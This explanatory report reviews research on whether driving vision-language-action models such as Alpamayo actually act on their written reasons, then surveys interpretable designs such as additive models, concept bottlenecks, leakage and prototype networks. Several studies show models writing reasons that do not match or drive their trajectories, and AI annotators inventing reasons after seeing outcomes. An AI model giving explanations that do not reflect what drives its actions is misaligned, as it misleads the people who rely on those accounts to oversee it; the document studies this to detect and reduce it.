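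The sentences could not affect the driving because the controller never received them. Driving vision-language-action models (VLAs) instead write their reasons before generating the trajectory, so the reasons could influence it.

### How Alpamayo produces reasons and a trajectory

Researchers have tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo models for this influence more closely than any other driving VLAs. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a design with two networks. The main one, or backbone, is Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model trained to reason about physical situations. It receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, navigation instructions, then writes a short reasoning trace. The second network, the action expert, then generates about six seconds of driving as 64 pairs of numbers, each giving an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends).

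The action expert is a kind of diffusion model, which turns random numbers into a trajectory in small steps. During training, it receives a mixture of a recorded trajectory and random noise,

mixture = t × recorded + (1 − t) × noise

where t runs from 0 to 1, and it learns to predict the difference, recorded − noise. Suppose the recorded acceleration at one moment is −2 (braking) and the noise is 1. The difference is −3, so ten steps of −0.3 lead from the noise to the right answer. On the road there is no recorded trajectory, and the expert has to predict the direction of each step from the images, the car's motion and the reasoning trace.

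The expert therefore has access to both the text and the backbone's record of the images. If the images show a pedestrian, it can brake whatever the text contains. In this design, the written reasons can affect the trajectory but don't have to.

NVIDIA trained the backbone to write its reasons using labels called "chains of causation". Labels in earlier datasets included vague advice to be careful and irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. Some also explained a driver's action by events that hadn't happened yet. To avoid these problems, human annotators first watch only the two seconds before a decision and mark the factors that might matter. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list (seven options for speed and eight for steering) and write a sentence linking it to the factors they marked.

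People produce or check only about a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 write the rest. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 2,000 and scored the structured labels 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form reasons. Its grades agreed with human grades 92% of the time. The labels explain why a recorded driver probably acted, so they can teach the driving model to write good reasons for a person's driving, but they can't guarantee that the model drives for those reasons.

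The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. It rewards the model for reasoning that another AI model grades as good, for trajectories that match the reasoning, and for trajectories that are safe and accurate.

### Does writing reasons improve driving?

NVIDIA's results suggest that they do. Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories. In simulations where the car's movements changed what it saw next, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. Reinforcement learning raised the reasoning's quality score by 45% and its consistency with the trajectory by 37%. In a test car, the whole process took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 1.4 metres.

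These gains don't show that the model uses its written reasons when it drives. Learning to explain why drivers stop could train the backbone to detect pedestrians and signals, which would help the action expert even if it didn't use the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning "functional" if it improves performance, which it can do without being faithful.

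One study compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning, using 200 driving samples. A human annotator judged whether the two versions' reasons differed substantially and whether each matched the scene. Reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory even when the reasons stayed much the same or got worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the reasons improved too, so the reasons and the trajectory weren't completely unrelated. The study had only one annotator, and some categories contained few samples.

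Rewarding a model only for the quality of its reasoning can make it drive worse. In an NVIDIA experiment cited by Chembu and colleagues, doing so increased trajectory error. NVIDIA added the reward for consistency to prevent this.

By late 2026, researchers were testing two released models, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, which has about 10 billion parameters. *Alpamayo-R1* describes reinforcement learning as part of R1's training, but Manalu and colleagues write that R1 had only supervised training and that Alpamayo-1.5 added reinforcement learning. The accounts may differ because NVIDIA released a version of R1 from before reinforcement learning. If so, tests of the released R1 can't show whether rewarding consistency worked, and the results for Alpamayo-1.5 are more informative.

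### Editing the reasons and keeping the scene

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the reasons affect the trajectory by running each model normally, changing the text it had written, and generating the trajectory again from the same images and random seed. They did this with both Alpamayo models, AutoVLA and ORION. AutoVLA generates its trajectory as a continuation of its text. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene and passes a summary to a separate planner, which doesn't receive the text itself.

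They made five kinds of edit:

- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace the text with meaningless symbols of the same length.
- **Swap:** insert a decision that the model wrote for another scene.
- **Rewrite:** have a language model change the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- **Negate:** use a fixed template to contradict the decision, for example by replacing a reason to stop with a statement that the path is clear.

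Rewording a text can move the trajectory a little even if the meaning stays the same, so the researchers also paraphrased each text and subtracted the paraphrase's effect. For example, if reversing a decision moved the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moved the path by 0.3 metres, the change in meaning would account for 0.6 metres. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

The table shows how far each change moved the planned path on average, in metres. The figures for the edits are what remains after subtracting the paraphrase's effect. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded driving, with 799 and 349 test scenes respectively.

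| Model and test scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

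AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing their text than to changes in its meaning. AutoVLA's path moved by about half a metre when the text was removed, but hardly at all when the text contained a decision from a different scene. This may be partly because a missing text is unlike anything in the model's training. The same objection applies to covering parts of an image with black patches. ORION's low sensitivity is less surprising, since its planner doesn't receive the text.

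Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of its written reasons. All three edits that changed the decision moved its path by about half a metre or more on average, which was 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres, enough to put a car in the crosswalk instead of behind it. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly only to rewritten decisions. If Manalu and colleagues are right about the training, reinforcement learning may have strengthened the link between text and trajectory, although a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish that.

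Manalu and colleagues call the link between the written reasons and the driving weak, largely because editing the reasons had much less effect than blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car that can't see the road has almost nothing to drive by. The edited text also contradicted the images, and a car should ignore a false statement that the path is clear when its cameras show a pedestrian. But a passenger would still be wrong to take the written reason as the cause of the car's behaviour.

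Alpamayo-1.5's written reasons can influence its path without being necessary for it. False text moved the path considerably, but deleting the text changed the path barely more than paraphrasing it did. This makes sense if the text usually repeats what the action expert can already learn from the images.

In an earlier study that Manalu and colleagues discuss, Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning. They found that planning could remain strong without it and concluded that the reasoning was a by-product. Comparing separately trained models shows whether learning to reason is useful, but testing whether a model uses the reasoning it wrote requires editing that model's text.

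### When the stated direction and the path disagree

A reason can also fail more simply, by describing a manoeuvre the car doesn't make. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right and checked which side the planned path ended on.

AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), both close to chance. For Alpamayo-1.5, the typical end point after "left" was one centimetre from that after "right".

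The comparison may understate how often Alpamayo's driving matches its stated direction. Its training labels include "nudges", small movements around an obstacle after which the car returns to its original position in the lane. A car could nudge left around a parked van as stated and still finish slightly to the right because the road bends. A better test would measure the car's path relative to the lane as it passes the obstacle. The result does show that a passenger couldn't predict from Alpamayo's stated direction where the car would end up.

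AutoVLA's text was the better description of its path, yet changing the meaning of that text had little effect on the path. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left, for example, could cause both the sentence and the turn. A passenger could then predict the turn from the sentence even though the sentence didn't cause it.

### Erasing the object that a model names

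Manalu and colleagues tested whether the reasons depend on the scene by erasing the object that a model had named, then having the model write new reasons and plan a new path. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. They used the image-editing tool that people had rated highest of three, with an average of 4.61 on a five-point scale. It could also remove shadows and reflections.

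The new reasons never treated the erased object as still present. This is reassuring, because a model that merely repeated common phrases about pedestrians would sometimes mention one that wasn't there. But the test is fairly easy to pass, since the model only has to avoid naming something missing from its input.

The trajectories didn't always follow the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right. The planned path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected every case by hand but give examples of this failure without reporting how often it occurred.

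### Causal questions and contradictory reasons

Chembu and colleagues studied a related question, whether driving models understand what matters in a scene. Their benchmark has 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes. Some are about what would change if, for example, the traffic light turned red, and others are about whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red at the time. The team tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose vision-language models.

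Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, had the best score at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. The highest-scoring driving model, ImpromptuVLA, got 69.3%. Four driving models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9%.

Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason-2, which the comparison treats as its parent model. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for consistency between reasons and trajectories lowered the score, because it could discourage reasoning about situations that differ from ordinary driving. OpenREAD, whose developers separately rewarded it for answering questions well, scored only 2.3 points below its own parent. But the argument is based on three models that differ in many ways, and nobody retrained one of them with a different reward. It also assumes that the account of R1's training applies to Alpamayo-1.5.

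A low score may partly reflect difficulty with the test format. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo to explain its driving, not to answer multiple-choice questions, and the benchmark marked an answer wrong if its software couldn't read it. Another model, ORION, scored zero on all the multiple-choice questions, probably for this reason.

Models that answered more questions correctly didn't plan more accurate paths. Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and trajectory error was close to zero (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the smallest trajectory error (0.68 metres) but ranked seventh on the questions. This result doesn't show whether any particular model acts on its reasons, since a model could closely follow poor reasons.

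A more direct test gave the models a changed premise, such as a red light in place of a green one, and asked for a new trajectory. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo-1.5's stayed the same in 34.0% and changed appropriately in 16.8%. WiseAD, another driving VLA, changed its path appropriately most often, in 48.7% of cases. The cameras still showed the original scene, so to respond appropriately the models had to give a sentence more weight than the images, as in the editing experiments.

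Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' reasons with five contradictory ones in a single scene, in which the car was accelerating straight ahead through a green light. One text warned of a pedestrian, another called for emergency braking at a red light, and the others called for accelerating, turning left and turning right. They repeated the test while hiding the camera images, the record of the car's motion, or both.

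With the images available, the five texts produced nearly identical paths in both Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD. Without the images, OpenREAD's paths began to differ, and they spread further apart when the record of the car's motion was also removed. OpenREAD could therefore use the text but relied on the images when it had them. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close together even without the images and the motion record.

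Chembu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo's trajectory generator never uses the written reasons. That conflicts with Manalu and colleagues' test of 349 scenes, in which changing the meaning of the reasons moved Alpamayo-1.5's path. The larger test is better evidence. If the path doesn't respond when the text is the only information left, that could also mean the inserted text never reached the trajectory generator, and a single scene can't rule that out. Alpamayo-1.5 may also use its reasons in some situations and ignore them in others, for example when the car is already moving quickly through a clear intersection.

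### Copying the reasons of a rule-based planner

One proposed repair, in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is to take the reasons from rule-based planners, which are conventional programs whose steps engineers can record. The reasons then describe the steps that actually produced the trajectory. For example, a planner might find that the car ahead is 12 metres away when the safe gap is 18 metres, compare several manoeuvres, reject the unsafe ones and choose to slow down.

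Gao and colleagues recorded three planners in simulation and used the most reliable one for each type of scene. They converted the records into text with four parts: the scene, the active constraint, the options considered and the decision. They then trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to write this text and the trajectory that followed. The training data came from 520 scenarios.

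The model drove better when it was trained with reasons. With three cameras, its average error over three seconds fell from 0.47 without reasons to 0.28 with concise reasons and 0.26 with detailed ones. The share of paths that missed the target by more than a set amount fell from 8.3% to 6.4%. With eight cameras, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.26. Concise reasons provided most of the benefit and took less time to generate.

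The choice of planner also mattered a great deal, because a model that learns from a planner's reasons also learns its mistakes. With detailed reasons from a single planner, the three-camera error was 0.40 for the best of the three planners and 3.60 for the worst, which was designed for lane changes and handled turns badly.

The comparisons all measure how closely the model copied the planners' trajectories, not how well it would drive on a road. Gao and colleagues describe the reasoning as tied to the motion "by construction", but this is true only of the planner. The vision-language model learns to produce reasoning and a trajectory that match, and it might still generate the trajectory mainly from the images. The improvement suggests the text is useful, either during training or while the model plans. Editing the text, as Manalu and colleagues did, would help show which.

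### Rewarding reasons that fit together

Foutter and colleagues tried to make the reasons more faithful with a critic called Pinocchio. The driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then produces a trajectory. The critic, a smaller vision-language model, estimates the probability that each of five links is consistent:

1. The description matches the images.
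2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The decision follows from the justification.
4. The trajectory carries out the decision.
5. The trajectory also fits the justification.

Reinforcement learning then increases

reward = −(trajectory error) + Σ λ log(probability that a link is consistent)

where the sum covers the five links and λ sets the importance of each. There is also a small technical reward for using the right format. If every link has a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to about −0.53. If one link drops to 0.1, because the model writes that it will brake and then accelerates, the sum falls to −2.72. A single contradiction is therefore costly even when the rest of the account is sound.

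Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, labelled the examples used to train the critic. On a sample of 100 accounts, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of judgements, depending on the link. The critic's balanced accuracy was 87%.

The table compares four versions of the driving model on about 20,000 German and 15,000 American scenes. Consistency is the percentage of accounts in which Gemini rated every link consistent.

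| Training | Error, Germany | Consistency, Germany | Error, US | Consistency, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% | 5.48 | 31.8% |
| Reward for trajectory only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 3.75 | 47.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 3.80 | 62.4% |
| Reward for trajectory and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 3.86 | 64.8% |

Pinocchio raised the consistency of the model's reasons by about 17 to 18 percentage points compared with rewarding the trajectory alone, but it also increased trajectory error by 3% to 4%. Driving performance was still much better than before reinforcement learning.

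Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasons to help most in unusual situations. They used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their Pinocchio-trained model wrote an appropriate reason and acted on it in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to yield to a fallen cyclist but then steered without slowing down, while the Pinocchio-trained model braked.

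The consistency scores are also limited because Gemini both labelled the critic's training examples and graded the final models, so the driving model may have learned to meet Gemini's particular standard of consistency. More importantly, Foutter and colleagues point out that consistent accounts don't show that a model acts only through its reasons. They prove that such a model would produce consistent accounts, but a model could also choose its trajectory from the images and write a consistent account to go with it.

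### Hiding the outcome from the annotator

The third repair concerns how AI annotators write the reasons that driving models learn from. These annotators often have access to what the driver did next, which can lead them to invent a reason for it. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a model write reasons with and without the recorded trajectory. Human raters found severe fabrications in 50% of the reasons written with the trajectory and 29% of those written without it. In one case, the model explained a turn by citing a mandatory-turn sign that didn't exist.

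This is relevant to Alpamayo's labels too. NVIDIA instructs its AI annotators to identify possible causes from the first two seconds of video, but the annotators have access to the outcome when they select which causes to keep. The two-second limit should prevent them from citing later events, but they could still favour whichever visible object best fits what happened.

Huang and colleagues' solution is to make a model commit itself before it sees any trajectories. The model first studies the scene and writes a decision with its reasons. It then receives several possible trajectories and has to choose the one that best matches its decision. The reward for each attempt is

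reward = (1 if the choice is correct, otherwise 0) × (share of reasoning criteria met)

The correct choice is the one closest to what the human driver did. Another model writes the criteria for each scene in advance, without access to the recorded trajectory. An attempt that meets 70% of the criteria earns 0.7 if the choice is correct and nothing otherwise, so the model can't earn a reward by defending the wrong manoeuvre well.

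On 500 difficult scenes, an 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly 28.1% of the time when it received the scene and the trajectories together. Showing it the trajectories later raised this to 56.6% without any training. After training that rewarded only correct choices, the model chose correctly 61.1% of the time when it saw the trajectories from the start and 76.4% when they were delayed. Adding the reasoning criteria raised accuracy with the delay to 77.9% and raised an AI-graded score for causal faithfulness from 0.44 to 0.66.

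The improvement was on a multiple-choice test, in which the model selects a path from a prepared list and never has to produce one or deal with the consequences of following it. Copying answers from a much larger model gave an even higher test score, 84.1%, but lowered the average score on general visual tasks from 54.8% to 51.8%. The reward-based method raised that average slightly, to 56.1%.

Writing the decision before choosing a trajectory makes it harder for the model to pick an answer and then invent a reason for it. But the model still has the images when it chooses the trajectory, so it can ignore what it wrote, even though it is instructed to treat that decision as binding. Changing the written decision from "stop for the pedestrian" to "continue at the same speed" before the model chooses a trajectory would show how often it ignores the decision.

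## How can readable factors be built into a model's computation?

A driving VLA's trajectory may not depend on its written reasons, because the camera images also reach the part that generates the trajectory. Designers can prevent this by giving the final step only readable factors, or concepts. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for a person to be able to interpret such a model. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the person. The concepts must fully determine the output. The model must also combine them in a way the person can follow.

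The braking sum meets all three conditions, but only because a separate step has already detected the pedestrian. Additive models, concept bottlenecks and prototype models extend the idea to harder problems, but each has trouble meeting at least one of the conditions.

### Adding up curves

An additive model replaces each fixed contribution in the braking sum with a curve:

output = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

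Here b is a constant and each curve f depends on one input. Suppose b is −1.0 in a braking model. A pedestrian 15 metres away adds 2.0, a speed of 50 kilometres per hour adds 0.6 and a wet road adds 0.3, so the score is 1.9 and the car brakes. The user sees these contributions in a bar chart and can check the distance curve to see what the model would add if the pedestrian were 40 metres away.

There are two common ways to learn the curves. An explainable boosting machine builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only that curve's input. A neural additive model trains a small neural network for each input. People can't read the network's weights, but a graph of its output against its one input shows everything the network does.

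In the best-known example, from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Doctors could find the fault by reading the model and fix it by changing one term.

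A plain sum can't represent interactions. In the earlier braking example, the force was 6 for a pedestrian alone, 10 for a pedestrian on a wet road, and 0 without a pedestrian, whether the road was wet or dry. The least-squares additive model for these four cases starts at −1, adds 8 for a pedestrian, and adds 2 for a wet road. It is wrong by 1 in every case, so it applies a braking force of 1 on an empty wet road.

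Explainable boosting machines can therefore include a few terms that depend on two inputs, which the user sees as a coloured grid instead of a curve. This corrects the predictions but makes the model harder to read. We could write the braking force as 6 for a pedestrian plus 4 for a pedestrian on a wet road, so the wet road has no effect of its own. Or we could keep the sum above and add a grid that contributes +1 when both factors or neither are present and −1 otherwise. The two versions give the same force in all four cases, but the first displays "wet road: 0" and the second "wet road: 2". The software has to follow a fixed convention for choosing between them, and the user has to know it.

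Additive models also need inputs that mean something to begin with. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would tell a passenger nothing.

### Predicting concepts first

A concept bottleneck model deals with raw images by splitting the work in two. One network, g, predicts named concepts from the image x, and a second, usually simpler model, f, predicts the output from those concepts alone:

output = f(g(x))

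In a car, g might score a pedestrian at 0.9, a wet road at 1 and a green light at 1, and f could be the braking sum. The total would be 0.9 × 2.0 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1.0) = 1.3, and the car would brake. If the "pedestrian" is really a poster, an engineer can set that concept to 0. The total then falls to −0.5 and the car drives on.

This correction intervenes only on the model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may help a model predict arthritis without causing it, so correcting the model's score for swelling can improve its prediction even though reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the patient.

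Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** train g to predict the concepts from images, and separately train f to predict the output from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** train g first, then train f on the concepts that g predicts, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** train both at once to minimise (output error) + λ × (concept error), where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

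They tested these on 36,369 knee X-rays, using 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. They also tested them on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. For X-rays, the table shows the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Training | X-ray grading error | Birds misidentified |
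|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Its concept predictions had an average error of about 3% on the bird attributes, compared with about 9% when Koh and colleagues tried to read the same attributes out of an ordinary network after training.

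Correcting concepts improved predictions considerably. On X-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts with their true values cut the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On bird images, accuracy improved little until several concepts were corrected, partly because the experiment chose which attributes to correct at random. Independent training gave the best results once every concept was correct, because f had learned from true concepts, but it gave slightly worse results on X-rays with no corrections. One joint model with a very low λ got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected, an early sign that its concept scores did not measure the concepts they were named after.

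The corrections in these tests came from the dataset's labels, not from radiologists or birdwatchers, so the tests simulated experts who never make mistakes.

Labelling is the most demanding part. Labelling 112 attributes in every bird photograph takes about 1.3 million judgements. The judgements in this dataset were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave all its members the same attributes. But a model that learns from concepts may need fewer examples. On X-rays, the sequential model needed a quarter of the data to do about as well as the ordinary network.

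### When a concept carries a hidden message

Suppose the bottleneck car scores "pedestrian ahead" at 0.90 when there is a pedestrian and its own dashboard brake light is off, and at 0.99 when the light is on. If f brakes only above 0.95, the car brakes for the pedestrian only when the light is on. The screen would show "pedestrian ahead" and the concept would count as correct in both cases. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that concept scores carry information about more than the concepts they are named after.

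Joint training encourages leakage, because any extra information that g can pass to f reduces the output error. But leakage can also happen by accident. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts, "this digit is a 4" and "this digit is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two concept scores. Because neither concept was ever present, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

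The scores leaked information about whether a digit was odd or even because they were probabilities, which depend on how much the digit resembles a 4 or a 5. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even a low score for 4 can help distinguish a 9 from a 0. The scores leaked even though Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept network first, without reference to odd and even, so training the two stages separately doesn't prevent leakage. Giving the model spare capacity for unnamed concepts didn't prevent it either, nor did removing correlations between the named ones.

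One way to measure leakage, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adopts, is to subtract the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the true concepts from the accuracy the model achieves. For the digits, that is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it for each concept using mutual information I and entropy H:

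leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept; output) − I(true concept; output)] / H(output))

Suppose the car brakes in half of all scenes, so the entropy of braking is 0.693 nats. If the true presence of a pedestrian carries 0.20 nats of information about braking and the model's score carries 0.40, the leakage is (0.40 − 0.20)/0.693 = 0.29. A second measure applies the same idea to the information one concept's score carries about another concept.

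Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared two bottleneck models that both got about 99% of the concepts and 99% of the answers right. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model did as well as a final step trained on true concepts, while the other fell 30 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the leakage score correlated with this shortfall at 0.49 to 0.84.

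*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six bottleneck models on three image collections. One collection has 158 object classes but only 40 concepts, all of them parts that many classes share. A classifier given the true concepts got the class right only about 12% of the time. Three models that passed on concepts as yes-or-no values scored 9% to 10%. The three that passed on finer-grained values scored 71% to 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. They also identified about 98% of the concepts correctly, but most of their accuracy on classes must have come from information that the concept names didn't describe.

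Besides leakage, a concept can differ from its name because the model uses evidence from the wrong part of the image. Alshami and colleagues tested this on bird photographs. Grad-CAM placed only 26% to 40% of the evidence for a concept on the relevant part of the bird, while another attribution method placed 53% to 68% there, so the exact figures depend on the method. Edited images gave clearer results. When an image generator changed one attribute of a bird, the models recognised the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance. They seem to have memorised which attributes go together in each species. Giving every member of a species identical labels, as Koh and colleagues did, may encourage this, since a network can then identify the species first and infer the attributes from it.

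### Repairing the leak, or controlling it

The simplest fix is to round every concept score to yes or no before passing it on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the answer, and accuracy dropped from a high level to nearly 50%, as it should. Rounding also discards uncertainty, since a score of 0.55 becomes a plain "yes". The same work recovered some of that uncertainty by running the concept network many times with random parts switched off, rounding the concepts each time, and averaging the resulting answers.

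Rounding makes leakage much harder, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry a lot of information about an image. When the concept list is incomplete, rounding can also greatly reduce accuracy, as the drop to around 10% shows.

Other repairs limit what information each concept can carry or what it can influence. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains each part of the concept layer to keep only the information about its own concept. In tests by Alshami and colleagues, this model had the best accuracy on birds, 74%, but got only 72% of the concepts right, compared with 95% or 96% for the other five models. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts can influence each other and the answer. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models how concepts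 depend on one another, and checks for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels contain no information about the answer, so a model that still predicts it well must be using other information. The new model showed no sign of leakage, whereas an older one that learns without human concept labels leaked strongly.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with almost no leakage (0.0017, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for three others) predicted the answer directly from the image. Its concepts carried no hidden information because the prediction didn't have to go through them.

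*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to them will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes letting the extra information through but keeping it separate from the concepts, in a residual (the part of the computation that bypasses them). Training also penalizes wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values, which teaches the final step to respond to corrections.

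Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts and a residual of 500 unnamed values. Accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and correcting concepts still improved it. For each species, both models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 2.0 without the extra penalty.

This is good evidence that the named concepts in such a model affect its output. It doesn't show how much of the output they account for, because 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones, and the 26-point gain in accuracy must come from outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't explain what its concepts leave out either. That is fair, provided the user knows the explanation is partial. The final step in this model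 is a weighted sum, so a display could add up the residual's contributions and show them as a separate bar labelled "other".

### Matching parts of stored images

Some models explain an answer by pointing to similar examples. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) treats these instance-based models as one of three main families of interpretable models, alongside models based on rules and models based on feature importance. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents the bird classifier that Rudin describes, which compares a bird's head and throat with those in training photographs.

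The network turns each patch of a photograph into a list of features and measures its distance d from each stored prototype, which is the feature list of a patch from a training image. It converts the distance into a similarity,

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a very small number. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69. For each prototype, the network keeps the score of the best-matching patch, and a weighted sum of these scores decides the species. The user sees pairs of image patches with a score for each pair. Nobody has to label wing colours or beak shapes, because the examples take the place of names.

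The drawback is that the network doesn't show what makes two patches similar. A person who sees two striped heads will assume that the stripes matter, but the network may have matched the colour or the lighting. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed how much the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's. They made a prototype of a bird's head match another bird's belly by adding noise too faint for people to notice. Image compression that people barely notice also affected the similarity scores.

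The sum is faithful in the narrow sense that the scores it adds determine the answer, but people can still draw the wrong explanation from the pictures. The outlined patch can also mislead, because its features can depend on a much larger area of the image, as in Kim and Canny's steering network.

### Driving from thirteen numbers

Researchers built a driving system with readable factors in the middle before the term "concept bottleneck" was in common use. Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, trained a network to convert a camera image into 13 numbers: the car's angle to the road, its distances from nearby lane markings, and its distances from the cars ahead in its own and neighbouring lanes. A short hand-written program then drove the car using those numbers and its speed. The steering rule was

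steering = C × (angle − distance from lane centre / road width)

where C is a constant that depends on driving conditions. Suppose the road is 8 metres wide and the car is 0.4 metres left of centre, pointing 0.05 radians to the right. The rule gives 0.05 − 0.4/8 = 0, so the wheel stays straight and the car drifts back towards the centre. When the car came up behind a slower one, the program moved to the left lane if it was free, otherwise to the right lane if that was free, and otherwise slowed down.

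This design avoids two of the problems above. No one had to label the images by hand, because the racing simulator TORCS recorded the true distances for all 484,815 training images while a person played it for 12 hours. The design also prevents leakage, because a hand-written rule uses a distance of 12.3 metres only as a distance and can't learn to extract other information encoded in the decimals.

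In the simulator, the car drove without collisions on tracks it hadn't trained on. It typically misjudged the distance to lane markings by 15 to 30 centimetres and the distance to the car ahead by 4.7 metres. A network that steered directly from images often hit other cars, but it had trained on only about 80,000 images, so the comparison doesn't show that readable factors made the driving safer.

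The car also can't respond to anything the 13 numbers leave out, including pedestrians, traffic lights and anything behind it. The program handled the missing rear view by assuming that its own car was faster than the rest of the traffic. An engineer can spot all of these gaps by reading the list, just as they can spot the missing red light in the braking sum. Driving on city streets would require a far longer list and far more rules.

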